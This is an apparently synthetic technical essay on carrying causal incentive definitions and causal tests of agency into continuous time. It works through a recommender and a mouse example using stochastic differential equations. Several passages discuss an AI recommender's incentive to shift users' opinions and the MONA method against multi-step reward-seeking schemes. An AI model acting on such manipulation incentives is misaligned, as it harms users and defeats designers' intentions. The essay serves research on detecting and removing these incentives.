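# Causal definitions of agency and influence in continuous time

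## The discrete definitions and what it means for them to survive

Causal incentive analysis is a method from AI alignment research that uses a diagram of causes and effects to work out which parts of the world an AI system stands to gain by influencing. Closely related work gives a causal test for whether something is an agent. The formal definitions behind both assume finitely many variables, a separate moment of decision, and no feedback loops. Many real systems change continuously and react continually to the effects of their own actions. The question is whether the definitions still work for such systems and, if not, what has to change in them.

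A content recommender picks the posts for a social media feed, which a user scrolls on and off throughout the day. The posts shift the user's opinions a little, the shifted opinions change which posts the user clicks, and the clicks change the ranking that produces the next posts. A researcher might want to know whether the recommender has an incentive to move the user's opinions. The standard analysis begins by marking one node of a diagram as "the decision", but here the ranking keeps changing, with no first or second decision, and the user's opinion has a different value at every moment. The researcher can divide the day into steps and apply the definitions to those, which is the usual approach in the literature. It isn't obvious that steps of an hour and steps of a second give the same answer.

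The problem still matters because researchers regularly use the discrete framework. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses the framework's diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Graphs, models and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm leads the security company to call. The arrows imply that an experimenter who changes one variable may change its descendants but not its ancestors. For example, setting off the alarm by hand leads the company to call but doesn't affect whether there is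 a burglar.

A structural causal model adds to a graph the equations that specify how its variables depend on each other. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and its own noise term. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which every variable and noise term has finitely many possible values, the noise terms are independent, and the equations contain no loops. Once the noise terms are fixed, solving the equations from the top of the graph downwards gives every variable exactly one value.

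An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations alone. A *soft* intervention replaces the equation with some other rule, which may still depend on X's causes. Y_x is the value that another variable Y takes after the intervention do(X = x). These values can be nested, so Y_{X_d} is the value Y would take if X were as it would have been under decision d, while nothing else responded to d. In Carey and colleagues' running example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The nested value could then be the students' test results if attendance were what it would be for an online lecture, even though the lecture is not online. This excludes any benefit of the recording itself.

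Variables can carry information about each other without either causing the other, and d-separation is the rule for reading off from the graph when they cannot. Trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set Z of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B whose middle variable W belongs to Z, or
- a collider A → W ← B where neither W nor any descendant of W belongs to Z.

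If Z blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given Z in every model with this graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent given Z in at least one model with this graph. In the alarm example, the burglary and the earthquake are independent, but they become dependent once we know the phone has rung. Learning of an earthquake then makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

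A causal influence diagram is a loop-free causal graph in which some nodes are labelled "decision" and some "utility". Dec ​ision nodes have no equations, and a policy is a rule that supplies them. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when choosing. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

### Four incentives and one mouse

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example that is enough to illustrate everything that follows with numbers. A mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right (D). The squares are icy, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of going right is 0.75 × 0.9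 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and that of going left is 0.30, so the optimal policy is to go right.

In the original diagram, D → X → U, the cheese's location is part of the randomness in U. Adding a separate node for the location, C, with an arrow C → U, makes the differences between the incentives easier to see. The figures below are a new calculation on the enlarged diagram.

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey, Langlois, Ortega and Legg, gives four definitions of incentives for diagrams with a single decision. Each has a criterion that one can check on the graph alone. A graph meets the criterion exactly when at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so a particular model with that graph may still lack it.

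*Value of information* is the increase in best attainable utility from letting the decision depend on a further variable. A mouse that sees the cheese before it moves can always head for it and fails only because of the ice. Its expected utility is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the blind mouse, so the value of information of C is 0.05. On the graph, a variable can have value of information if it is d-connected to some utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The variable must not be downstream of the decision. Everitt and colleagues explain this restriction with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness, where an arrow from the resulting fitness back to the recommendation would create a cycle.

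A variable has a *response incentive* when every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on that variable. In symbols, for every optimal policy there is some do(X = x) and some setting ε of the noise with D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). The blind mouse has no response incentive on the cheese, because nothing connects C to its choice. If the mouse can see the cheese, moving the cheese changes where the mouse goes. The graph criterion is a directed path from the variable to the decision that remains after deleting the arrows from observations that have no value of information given the rest. Carey and colleagues apply this to counterfactual fairness, a formal standard that rules out decisions that respond causally to a protected attribute such as race or gender. If there is a response incentive on such an attribute, no optimal policy meets this standard.

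The *value of control* of a variable is the gain in the agent's best attainable utility if it could also choose the rule for that variable, that is, apply any soft intervention to it. With control over its own position, the mouse could stand on the right for certain and get 0.90, a gain of 0.20. With control over the cheese, it could place the cheese on the right and get 0.75, a gain of 0.05. The criterion is a directed path from the variable to a utility node, again after deleting the arrows from useless observations.

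Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour, since it includes things that the agent cannot bring about. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not any move could cause it. The *instrumental control incentive* is the repair, and of the four it is the definition that safety arguments lean on most directly. It is present when a decision changes expected utility by way of its effect on a given variable. Carey and colleagues' version spells out the quantifiers: for every optimal policy there must be a decision context pa (a set of values for what the agent observes) with positive probability, and an alternative decision d, such that

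E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

The left side is the expected utility when X alone behaves as if the agent had chosen d, and the right side is the expected utility under the optimal policy. If d is "left", the mouse's position behaves as if it had gone left, and expected utility is 0.30 instead of 0.70, so the mouse has a control incentive on its position. The mouse's choice doesn't affect where the cheese is, so both sides equal 0.70 and there is no control incentive on the cheese, even though the cheese has value of control. Control incentives have the simplest graph criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

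For a recommender with one decision, the diagram allows a control incentive on the user's later opinions, because the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect clicks, which are the utility. To remove this incentive, *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, computed from a model of the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the later opinions to the utility, so the diagram no longer allows the incentive.

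### Agents as systems that would adapt

All of this assumes that someone has already decided which node is the decision and which is the utility. Kenton and colleagues aim to derive those labels from experiments. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is "optimal" at reducing the flow, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

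Each ordinary variable also gets a mechanism variable, a node that represents the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is the slip probability for the mouse's position, the cheese probability for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. If the cheese probability changes from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, going left has an expected utility of 0.70 and going right 0.30, so the rule flips from "right" to "left". Lowering only the chance that the mouse lands where it meant to, from 0.75 to 0.25, also flips the rule. So there are arrows from the mechanisms of X and U into the mechanism of D. These run against the ordinary arrows D → X → U because the decision rule adapts to what will happen after the choice. A step-by-step test uses such arrows to identify decisions and utilities, and to distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from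 what serves it only as a means.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, express the same idea through three ingredients: an agent has options, its choice has consequences, and it adapts the choice to those consequences. In their example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler because water makes his grass green. If someone replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water, he will water less. Changing the variety is an intervention on a rule, and he can adapt to it. Changing the state of today's grass after he has settled on his policy is an intervention on a value, and his policy stays the same.

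Whether a borderline case counts as an agent depends on how much of the system's history one includes. If a heater began to cool the room, an installed thermostat would go on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is one. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished, frozen policy generally does not. In a one-shot diagram, the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Once time is included, it also depends on how quickly the system must adapt, because nearly any system adapts if its maker has time to change it.

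Mechanism variables also reveal a weakness in the verdict on the recommender. Suppose that engineers fit the model of the user to past clicks, as is usual. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the fitted model would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may well be steering opinions in a goal-directed way, although the graph of ordinary variables shows no control incentive. They acknowledge that the 2021 proposal was probably meant for predicted clicks computed in another way, but the graph alone does not distinguish the two methods. On their account, the graph criteria are reliable only when the rules behind all the non-decision variables are unaffected by other rules. This substantially limits the use of the criteria on machine learning systems, where one component's rule is often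 fitted to another component's behaviour.

### What the definitions assume

Five assumptions run through this work, and the recommender strains every one of them.

The discrete definitions assume that each variable takes finitely many values. There are then finitely many deterministic policies, so a best one always exists, and expected utility is an ordinary sum. The definition of a control incentive also requires a decision context with positive probability. If an opinion varies continuously, each exact value has probability zero, so when the recommender observes the opinion precisely, no context qualifies and the definition as written never applies.

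The incentive definitions compare one decision with one alternative. For longer interactions, the usual method is to draw one action node per time step, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, does. Much can then depend on how the steps are chosen. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose a training method meant to stop an AI system from learning multi-step schemes to obtain reward that its designers would not want it to have. The method optimises each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. They prove that a system choosing an action at step i under this method has a control incentive only on the state and rewards of step i, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it also has control incentives on all later states and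 rewards. They define a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. That is a sensible boundary when a program writes some tests and then some code, but for a feed that takes in clicks without pause, the modeller has to pick one. If steps last a day, the user's opinion this evening is part of the current step, and the system can have a control incentive on it. If they last an hour, that opinion belongs to a later step, and the proof rules the incentive out.

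The discrete definitions assume that there are no loops among the ordinary variables. Loop-free equations always have exactly one solution, and the basic form of d-separation also relies on there being no loops. Kenton and colleagues do allow loops among mechanism variables, as when two players' strategies each depend on the other's, but they have to assume that a unique solution exists under every intervention. Posts and opinions affect each other, so they form a loop. One can unroll it into an opinion at nine o'clock, posts at ten and an opinion at eleven, but then one must again choose a time step.

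Kenton and colleagues use repeated episodes to explain what it means to change a rule and let the mouse find out. Somebody puts the mouse back on the ice again and again, and the mouse adapts only on the basis of earlier rounds. An intervention on a rule holds in every round. One measures the mouse's own rule by watching many rounds (strictly, they concede, infinitely many) after its learning has settled down. An intervention on a value happens in one round after that point. They show the construction on a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They draw two rounds, with the second round's policy depending on the option and reward of the first, then remove the first round's outcomes from the diagram and merge each pair of rule nodes into one. Intervening on a merged node means setting the rule in both rounds, while observing it means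 observing the rule in the second. Nobody replays a user's day like this, and the user's opinions carry over to the next day.

The test for an agent needs rules that can be set separately from values. Some experiments must change how a variable depends on its causes without directly setting the variable, and others must set the variable without changing that dependence. The proof that the test works also assumes that an experimenter can install any deterministic rule. In a recommender that updates its weights after every click, the decision rule is itself a quantity that changes along with users' opinions, though perhaps more slowly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by intervening on rules at different timescales, evolutionary or human, but they present this as a possible extension and do not work it out.

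Everitt and colleagues list further limits of their work. They assume perfectly rational agents and a known diagram, and they regard influence diagrams as poorly suited to cases where an earlier outcome changes which variable affects which. That last limit matters more over a long stretch of time than within one decision, since causal relations have more opportunity to change.

### Four tests for a translated definition

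Replacing the sums in the discrete definitions with integrals is easy, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting continuous-time definitions still serve their purpose. Four tests check whether they do.

1. It has a definite value. Given a model, a policy and an intervention, there is exactly one answer. The discrete definitions get this for free from loop-free equations. In continuous time a policy that reacts at every instant may leave several courses of events possible, or none.
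2. It is not trivially zero, infinite or always true. A definition that gives every system the same verdict is well defined and useless.
3. It does not depend on an arbitrary time step. If the modeller cuts time into pieces, the verdict has to settle as the pieces shrink, and it has to settle on the same thing however the cutting was done.
4. It agrees with the discrete verdict wherever both apply. A system that really does make one choice among finitely many options should come out as it did before.

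Test 2 has a precedent in the discrete theory. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a variable as an agent if its decision rule is a rational response, for some utility function, to every setting of the other rules. A constant utility function makes everything an agent, since every response is then equally good. Calling a rock an agent with constant utility leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either. The paper therefore requires a *non-trivial* agent to behave differently under at least two settings of the other rules. In continuous time, the control incentive can become trivial for a different reason. It compares the actual decision with an alternative, and if the alternative lasts only for an instant, an opinion that moves gradually has no time to respond. The two sides of the formula are then equal for every variable,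 and no recommender has a control incentive on anything.

Test 3 allows a verdict to depend on durations that are facts about the system, such as a feed's ten-minute refresh interval, but not on a number that the modeller chose for convenience. The test also allows a definition to yield a rate, such as utility gained per minute of influence, where the original yields an amount. Test 4 then applies to the yes-or-no verdict. For example, a mouse that slides continuously across the ice after one choice should still have a control incentive on its final position and none on the cheese.

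Test 4 needs care because the discrete verdicts can be disputed. The redesigned recommender has no control incentive under the graph criterion, but Kenton and colleagues find that it may be adapting to how people's opinions shift. A translated definition should not have to reproduce one side of that disagreement. The fair comparison is with the original definition applied to a fully specified model, including its equations and rules. A verdict based on the graph alone is a weaker standard because two different systems can share the same graph.

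## Writing the world as a causal process in continuous time

A model of something that changes at every instant has to specify how each variable changes over time. A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) describes this change as a predictable rate, called the drift, plus random noise. A simple version of the content recommender can be written with two such equations.

Let A(t) be the share of posts at time t that favour some view, from 0 to 1. O(t) is the user's opinion, where 0 means no sympathy with the view and 1 means full agreement, and C(t) is the rate at which the user clicks. Time runs in days. The equations are

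dO = (A − O) dt + s dW_O

dC = (O − C) dt + s dW_C

and the recommender's payoff over T days is its total clicks, ∫₀ᵀ C(t) dt.

The drift of the opinion is A − O, so the opinion moves towards the content, faster the further away it is. The click rate follows the opinion in the same way. W_O and W_C are independent Brownian motions, the standard mathematical model of noise. Over a time step of length Δ, each changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation √Δ, regardless of its earlier changes. The number s sets the strength of the noise.

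Suppose s = 0.1, the opinion is 0.4 and all the content favours the view. Over the next hour the drift adds 0.025 to the opinion, and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.02. Over the next minute the drift adds only 0.0004, and the noise contributes about 0.003. The noise dominates at short range, so the curve of the opinion is jagged at every scale, but over days the drift wins. If A jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, an opinion and a click rate that both start at 0 reach averages of 0.63 and 0.26 after one day. (The noise can push both slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is better to think of them as scores.)

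A *path* is a variable's whole course over an interval of time, treated as one object. A *filtration* is the growing record of everything observed up to each moment, and a policy may set A(t) using only the record up to t. If the recommender sees clicks C but not opinions O, a simple policy is A(t) = π(C(t)) for some function π. The causal graph is then a loop, A → O → C → A. If the platform schedules the content in advance, the graph has no arrow from C to A.

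### Why the equations need a causal reading

The equations alone determine how the variables move together, but not what happens when someone intervenes. Without noise, the equations are dO/dt = A − O and dC/dt = O − C. Solving the second for O gives O = C + dC/dt, and substituting this into the first gives dO/dt = A − C − dC/dt. This new equation and the original second equation have the same solutions as the original pair.

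Now suppose the platform removes the button, so the click rate stays at 0. Under the original equations, the opinion still follows the content. Under the rewritten ones, dO/dt = A, so content held at 1 raises the opinion by one unit a day forever. The prediction therefore depends on which equation we assign to the click rate, because the intervention replaces that equation.

When a system is at rest, every rate of change is zero, so every equation has the form 0 = f and its left-hand side no longer shows which variable it governs. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) keeps that information by labelling each equation with the variable it governs.

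This mistake is easier to make when the system is noisy. Sokol and Hansen (2013), in *Causal Interpretation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, consider a Brownian motion X and a second variable Y that is a function of X, for example Y = X². Holding X at 0 should hold Y at 0. But Itô's lemma, the chain rule of stochastic calculus, lets us write dY = dt + 2X dW, where W is the Brownian motion driving X. Setting X to 0 in that equation leaves dY = dt, so Y increases steadily. The lemma is valid, but both terms come from the movements of X, and once the formula uses W in place of X, they no longer vanish when X stops moving.

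### Interventions as a limit of small steps

Sokol and Hansen define intervening on a variable in an SDE as deleting its equation and replacing the variable with a chosen value in the other equations. The value can be a constant or a function of the other variables' current values, so installing a new policy A = π(C) is also an intervention.

They take the pattern from chemistry. In their example, one chemical turns into another, both degrade, and the experimenter fixes the concentration of the first. Working from the reactions themselves gives the same equation for the second chemical as deletion and substitution do. They stress that this one example doesn't prove that the recipe is right in general.

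Their more general justification uses discrete models. They divide the period into steps of length Δ and compute each variable's next value from the current values, the drift times Δ, and the noise in that step. This is an ordinary structural causal model with arrows that only run forward in time, so the usual definition of an intervention applies. Sokol and Hansen prove that intervening in this model and then letting Δ shrink to zero gives, in the limit, the solution of the SDE with the deletion and substitution already made. The proof needs a Lipschitz condition, which says that a change in the variables changes the coefficients by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. Under that condition, the effect of an intervention doesn't depend on the choice of time step.

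The argument also assumes that interventions don't affect the noise, which no statistical test can check. The paper's example is an investor who shifts money between a safe asset and a risky one. A small investor's choices don't affect the random part of the price, but a large investor's may. In the recommender, the noise in the opinion stands for conversations, news and everything else outside the feed. If the feed changes what the user's friends talk about, the noise is no longer independent of the content, and the model must include a separate variable for the friends.

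If the definition does apply, one can often learn the effects of interventions from observation alone, whereas in ordinary causal graphs observation generally determines neither the graph nor the effects. The *generator* of a process is the operator that gives, for any smooth function of the state, the initial rate of change of the function's expected value from each starting point. For Brownian noise, it contains the drift and the covariances of the noise. Sokol and Hansen show that two SDEs with the same generator and the same starting distribution also have the same distribution after any intervention of the kind they define, if the coefficients and the intervention are Lipschitz. The result covers Lévy noise, which generalises Brownian motion by allowing jumps. They suggest using the result to predict, from data on unmodified yeast, the effect of switching off one of the 5,361 genes in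 a yeast model.

However, all the variables have to be observable, and the theorem needs the generator at every state, including states the system never visits. If the content is always π(C), nobody sees how the opinion changes at other combinations of content and click rate. A model in which the clicks themselves move the opinion then fits the data just as well as one in which the content moves it.

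The theorem also covers only distributions. Sokol and Hansen construct two SDEs for the same pair of variables, with the same distribution but opposite arrows. In both, setting the second variable leaves the distribution of the first unchanged. For given noise, however, the path of the first variable depends on the value of the second in only one of them. They expect such cases to be rare but have no proof. The case matters for incentives because a response incentive is present when an intervention changes the decision *for some setting of the noise*, and even perfect knowledge of all post-intervention distributions may not be enough to determine whether it does.

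### Whole paths as single variables

In *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, Boeken and Mooij (2026) treat each process as one variable whose value is a whole path. The recommender again has just three variables, A, O and C, as in a discrete diagram, but each has infinitely many possible values.

In their framework the variables on the right-hand side of an equation directly cause the one on the left. The general form is

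X(t) = f(t) + ∫₀ᵗ g dh.

The function f gives the starting value and any instantaneous relation to other variables. The function g describes the response to other processes, possibly to their entire past, and is integrated against h, which is time for drift and Brownian motion for noise. The integral maps the paths of the causes and the noise to a path, so each equation becomes a structural equation between paths. A *perfect intervention* replaces that equation with one fixed path. Boeken and Mooij's example is a ring of three genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, each of which suppresses the next. If an intervention keeps the first gene's messenger RNA at zero throughout, the first gene no longer suppresses the second, which then strongly suppresses the third.

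One can intervene on any process that g responds to, but not on the driving noise h, because a typical Brownian path moves too much. A single fixed path can serve as h only if its total movement, the sum of its absolute changes, stays finite as it is measured more finely. For the noise term of the opinion over one day, with s = 0.1, this sum is on average about 0.4 when measured hourly, 3 when measured every minute and 23 when measured every second, and it grows without limit. The stochastic integral is defined for such paths only because they are random in a particular way. Where the noise has constant strength, as in the recommender, the equations would still make sense for any continuous noise path, but they generally don't when the strength varies with the state. If somebody might influence part of the noise, or a parameter, the modeller can make it a separate process and let the drift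 respond to it.

Interventions have definite results only if the equations have a single solution. Boeken and Mooij require exactly one solution, up to events of probability zero, for all admissible paths of the remaining variables. This holds if responses are Lipschitz and grow at most linearly, and if no variable in a loop depends instantaneously on another variable in that loop. The policy A(t) = π(C(t)) violates the last condition, but substituting it into the opinion's equation gives dO = (π(C) − O) dt + s dW_O. If π is Lipschitz, this equation and the click equation meet the conditions, so the recommender still has one solution, with or without interventions. A policy that switches abruptly between 0 and 1 is not Lipschitz, and the next section covers such policies.

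### Reading independence and effects off the graph

Boeken and Mooij's *summary graph* has one node per process and can contain loops. If the platform schedules content in advance, the graph is A → O → C, and ordinary d-separation applies, so given the whole path of the opinion O, the content A provides no further information about the clicks C.

Graphs with loops need a more cautious rule, *σ-separation*. Observing the middle variable of a chain or fork always blocks the path in d-separation, but in σ-separation it does so only if the middle variable has an arrow, along that path, to a variable outside its strongly connected component. This component is the set of variables that the middle variable can reach by following arrows and that can also reach it. Boeken and Mooij prove that σ-separation in the graph implies independence of the variables' trajectories whenever the equations for each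 such component have a single solution.

The difference shows up if the ranking has learned weights R, updated from clicks, so that the loop is A → O → C → R → A. Under d-separation, the opinion and the weights are independent given the paths of A and C, because C blocks one route between them and A blocks the other. Under σ-separation, neither A nor C blocks a route, because all four variables belong to the same loop, so we can't conclude from the graph whether the opinion and the weights are independent.

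For SDEs with additive noise, Boeken and Mooij prove that the stronger d-separation rule holds even with loops. They divide time into steps, which unrolls the loops into an acyclic graph, and apply d-separation there. Then they show that the distribution of the stepwise process converges to that of the SDE. To preserve the independence, the convergence has to be in total variation, which compares the probabilities of all events. A path that stays flat between steps would not converge in this sense, because it jumps, while the true path is continuous with probability one. So they fill in the real noise between the steps. The theorem requires noise of constant strength that affects every variable and leaves no combination of variables noise-free. It therefore doesn't cover a recommender whose content is an exact function of its clicks if A has its own node, and only σ-separation is available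 in that case.

The same framework supports the *do-calculus*, three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observations. Stated for paths, with σ-separation as the test, they let one

1. drop an observation that is irrelevant given the others,
2. replace setting a variable with observing it, if nothing but the variable's own influence links the two cases, and
3. drop an intervention that makes no difference.

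With scheduled content, the second rule gives P(C | do(O)) = P(C | O), so clicks have the same distribution whether we observe a given path of the opinion or impose it. This fails when the policy reacts to clicks, because earlier clicks then affect the path of the opinion. When other observations are involved, the second and third rules also require that any set of observations that has positive probability without the intervention still has positive probability under it.

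The third rule yields the theorem closest to the graph criteria for incentives. If no directed path leads from one process to another, setting the first to any trajectory leaves the distribution of the second unchanged. With scheduled content, for instance, faking the click counts cannot change the user's opinion. A directed path doesn't guarantee an effect, however, because influences along it may cancel. In a system with feedback, the theorem may rule out very little. Once the recommender's graph includes C → A, every process in it can reach every other.

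The *time-split graph* recovers some of what the loop hides. It has a separate node for each process on each interval, such as "opinion before noon" and "opinion after noon", and no arrow runs from a later interval to an earlier one. If the equations depend only on current values, arrows from the past come only from the interval just before. The theorem about directed paths carries over when the noise in separate intervals is independent, and it then confirms that this afternoon's posts have no effect on this morning's opinion. Splitting also allows temporary interventions. Boeken and Mooij switch off a gene for the first half of a simulation and watch the circuit return to its usual oscillation. Finer cuts don't remove the loop, however, because content, opinion and clicks still affect each other within each interval, however short. (Keeping only isolated time points causes further problems,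 which come up later.)

### Four kinds of intervention

In a discrete model, "set the opinion to 0.5" has one meaning. In continuous time, it could mean setting the opinion's whole path, setting its value at one instant, or changing the drift so that it pushes the opinion toward 0.5. Setting an *action* at one instant differs from all of these. The table gives new calculations from the recommender's equations, with content scheduled in advance and each intervention starting at noon.

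| What changes | Example | Expected rise in opinion after u days | Expected extra clicks in the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole path | Hold O at 0.5 instead of 0.4 | 0.1 throughout | 0.037 |
| A state at one instant | Raise O by 0.1, then let go | 0.1e^(−u) | 0.026 |
| An action at one instant | Set A to 1 at noon exactly | 0 | 0 |
| The drift | Add 0.1 to the drift of O from then on | 0.1(1 − e^(−u)) | 0.010 |

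A change in the state persists because the next value of the opinion starts from the current one. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) gives an electrical example where the persistence is less obvious. A capacitor breaks if its charge exceeds 6, which would happen just after time 4 without intervention. Grounding the capacitor at time 4 sets the charge to zero, but the current continues, and the charge later swings back above 6. Opening the circuit between times 3 and 4 instead stops the current, and the charge then stays nearly constant and below 6. Setting the current to zero only at time 4 also prevents the break. Charge and current both persist, so whether an intervention succeeds depends on which of them it resets.

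Changing the content at a single instant doesn't affect the opinion, because content enters the opinion only through an integral over time, to which one instant contributes zero. Showing posts at full strength for a minute, when there would otherwise have been none, raises the opinion by about 0.0007. An instantaneous change to a variable has an effect only if the variable retains its value, whether or not we call it an action. If the ranking adjusted gradually, with an equation such as dA = (π(C) − A) dt, a jump in A at noon would fade over days, just as a jump in the opinion does.

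Changing the drift is the continuous-time counterpart of changing a rule while leaving the value free to respond. A common version is the *shift* intervention, which adds a constant to the drift. *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) examines what one can learn from the long-run distributions under several known shifts, and notes that if the shifts are unknown, those distributions don't determine the drift, even in linear systems. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) studies systems whose long-run distribution depends on an energy-like function, the potential. Each intervention it considers adds a term that involves only the variable acted on, so one can tell from that term which intervention took place.

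Strong enough changes to the drift approximate control of a whole path. Mooij and colleagues add a corrective term κ(ξ − X) that pushes X back towards a target ξ, and let κ grow without limit. For example, one could hold a wolf population constant by shooting any surplus and releasing wolves to cover any shortage. Their argument is for equations without noise, and when there is noise the path stays jagged at every finite κ, although the correction still reduces its variation. In the recommender with s = 0.1, a correction with κ = 99 reduces the opinion's long-run standard deviation under constant content from 0.071 to 0.007.

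### Paths that never occur naturally

The second rule of the do-calculus equates setting a path with observing it only for *almost all* paths that occur without intervention. With Brownian noise, the opinion has zero probability of staying constant for any length of time. So although P(C | do(O)) = P(C | O) holds in the scheduled recommender, we can't use it to find the effect on C of holding O at 0.5.

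Two models can make the same predictions about all natural behaviour but different predictions about that intervention. For example, both models could use the usual equation for the click rate, with one adding an extra drift of 1 that switches on permanently once the opinion has stayed perfectly still for an hour. Passive data canndistinguish the two, because the extra drift never switches on without intervention. If the opinion is held still, their predictions differ after an hour. Boeken and Mooij's framework permits such a response, since an equation may depend on the whole past of a cause outside its loop.

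This is consistent with Sokol and Hansen's result, which identifies the effect of constant settings. Their coefficients are Lipschitz functions of the current state alone, which excludes a switch triggered by an hour of stillness. In the recommender's click equation, if two opinion paths always stay within 0.01 of each other, their click rates do too, given the same noise. Natural paths that stay close to 0.5 therefore show approximately what holding the opinion there would do. The identification depends on an assumption about how smoothly causes act, which the data can't establish.

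For questions about incentives, changing the drift is often the safer experiment. By Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on SDEs, adding a bounded term to the drift of a noisy variable over a finite period changes how likely its paths are, but doesn't make any set of paths newly possible or impossible. Showing different posts changes the opinion's drift in this way. The opinion's path would still be as jagged as the actual one, so we can ask how it would affect clicks without assuming a path unlike those that occur naturally.

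### Choosing a model

If the noise is small or irrelevant to the question, ordinary differential equations are simpler. Mooij and colleagues set variables to constants from the start and study where the system settles. Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, let a variable follow any path from a chosen family, such as all periodic paths, and derive structural equations that map each cause's long-run path to that of its effect. If the share of favourable posts swings between 0 and 1 once a day, the opinion in the noise-free recommender eventually swings about 0.08 either side of 0.5 and peaks 5.4 hours after the content does.

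These long-run equations are exact and need no time step. Rubenstein and colleagues contrast them with step-by-step models, which need unlimited computation as the step shrinks and can't represent an intervention that oscillates once per step, because it looks constant when sampled at each step. The long-run equations require the system to settle into the same long-run behaviour from every starting point, and they leave out everything before it settles. They are therefore a poor choice for a payoff collected over one day, since after a day the opinion still retains 37% of its initial distance from constant content.

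Peters and Halpern explain that ordinary structural equations break down when a model has one variable per instant, because no instant comes immediately before another. They illustrate the problem with an endless list of yes-or-no variables, each equal to the next. The equations have two solutions, all "yes" and all "no", even though they contain no loop. Peters and Halpern's models avoid this problem by specifying directly which outcomes follow each allowed intervention, and differential equations are one way to compute those outcomes. The models can handle interventions that set a variable at a single instant, as well as systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a feed that changes its ranking rule at midnight.

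Peters and Halpern's models have no graph, so d-separation and the do-calculus are unavailable. But Peters and Halpern point out that any definition stated only in terms of interventions and outcomes still applies. The original definition of a control incentive, which compares expected utilities, could therefore carry over to their models, but the criterion of a directed path from the decision through a variable to the utility could not. Applying that criterion to a noisy recommender that reacts to its users requires a framework that has a graph and allows feedback, such as Boeken and Mooij's. If a single numerical effect is enough and the equations depend only on the current state, Sokol and Hansen's deletion and substitution gives that effect more simply.

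## When an optimal policy leaves no single outcome

A translated definition has a definite value only if each policy and each intervention lead to exactly one distribution of outcomes. So before translating a definition, one has to put the policy into the equations and check that they give exactly one distribution, both without intervention and after every intervention of interest.

Boeken and Mooij call their requirement of a single solution *essential unique solvability*. They state it for any group of processes, given the paths of all other processes. At each time, the solution must depend only on those paths and the noise up to that time. The group then has only one distribution when an intervention fixes the other processes.

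The main condition that guarantees this is the Lipschitz condition from the previous section. To state it exactly, let g be the response of a process in a loop, x the paths of the processes in that loop, and y the paths of everything outside it. For any two possible x₁ and x₂, the condition is

|g(t, x₁, y) − g(t, x₂, y)| ≤ K(t, y) · sup_{s≤t} |x₁(s) − x₂(s)|,

where K may depend on the time and on y but not on x₁ or x₂. Together with the limits on growth and on instantaneous dependence, this condition survives every perfect intervention, so the modeller has to check it only once. The policy is part of g, so it has to meet the condition too.

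The recommender from the previous section meets the Lipschitz condition. Its payoff is total clicks, and favourable content always leads to more of them, so its optimal policy is A = 1 throughout, and a constant policy satisfies any Lipschitz condition.

### Why optimal policies jump

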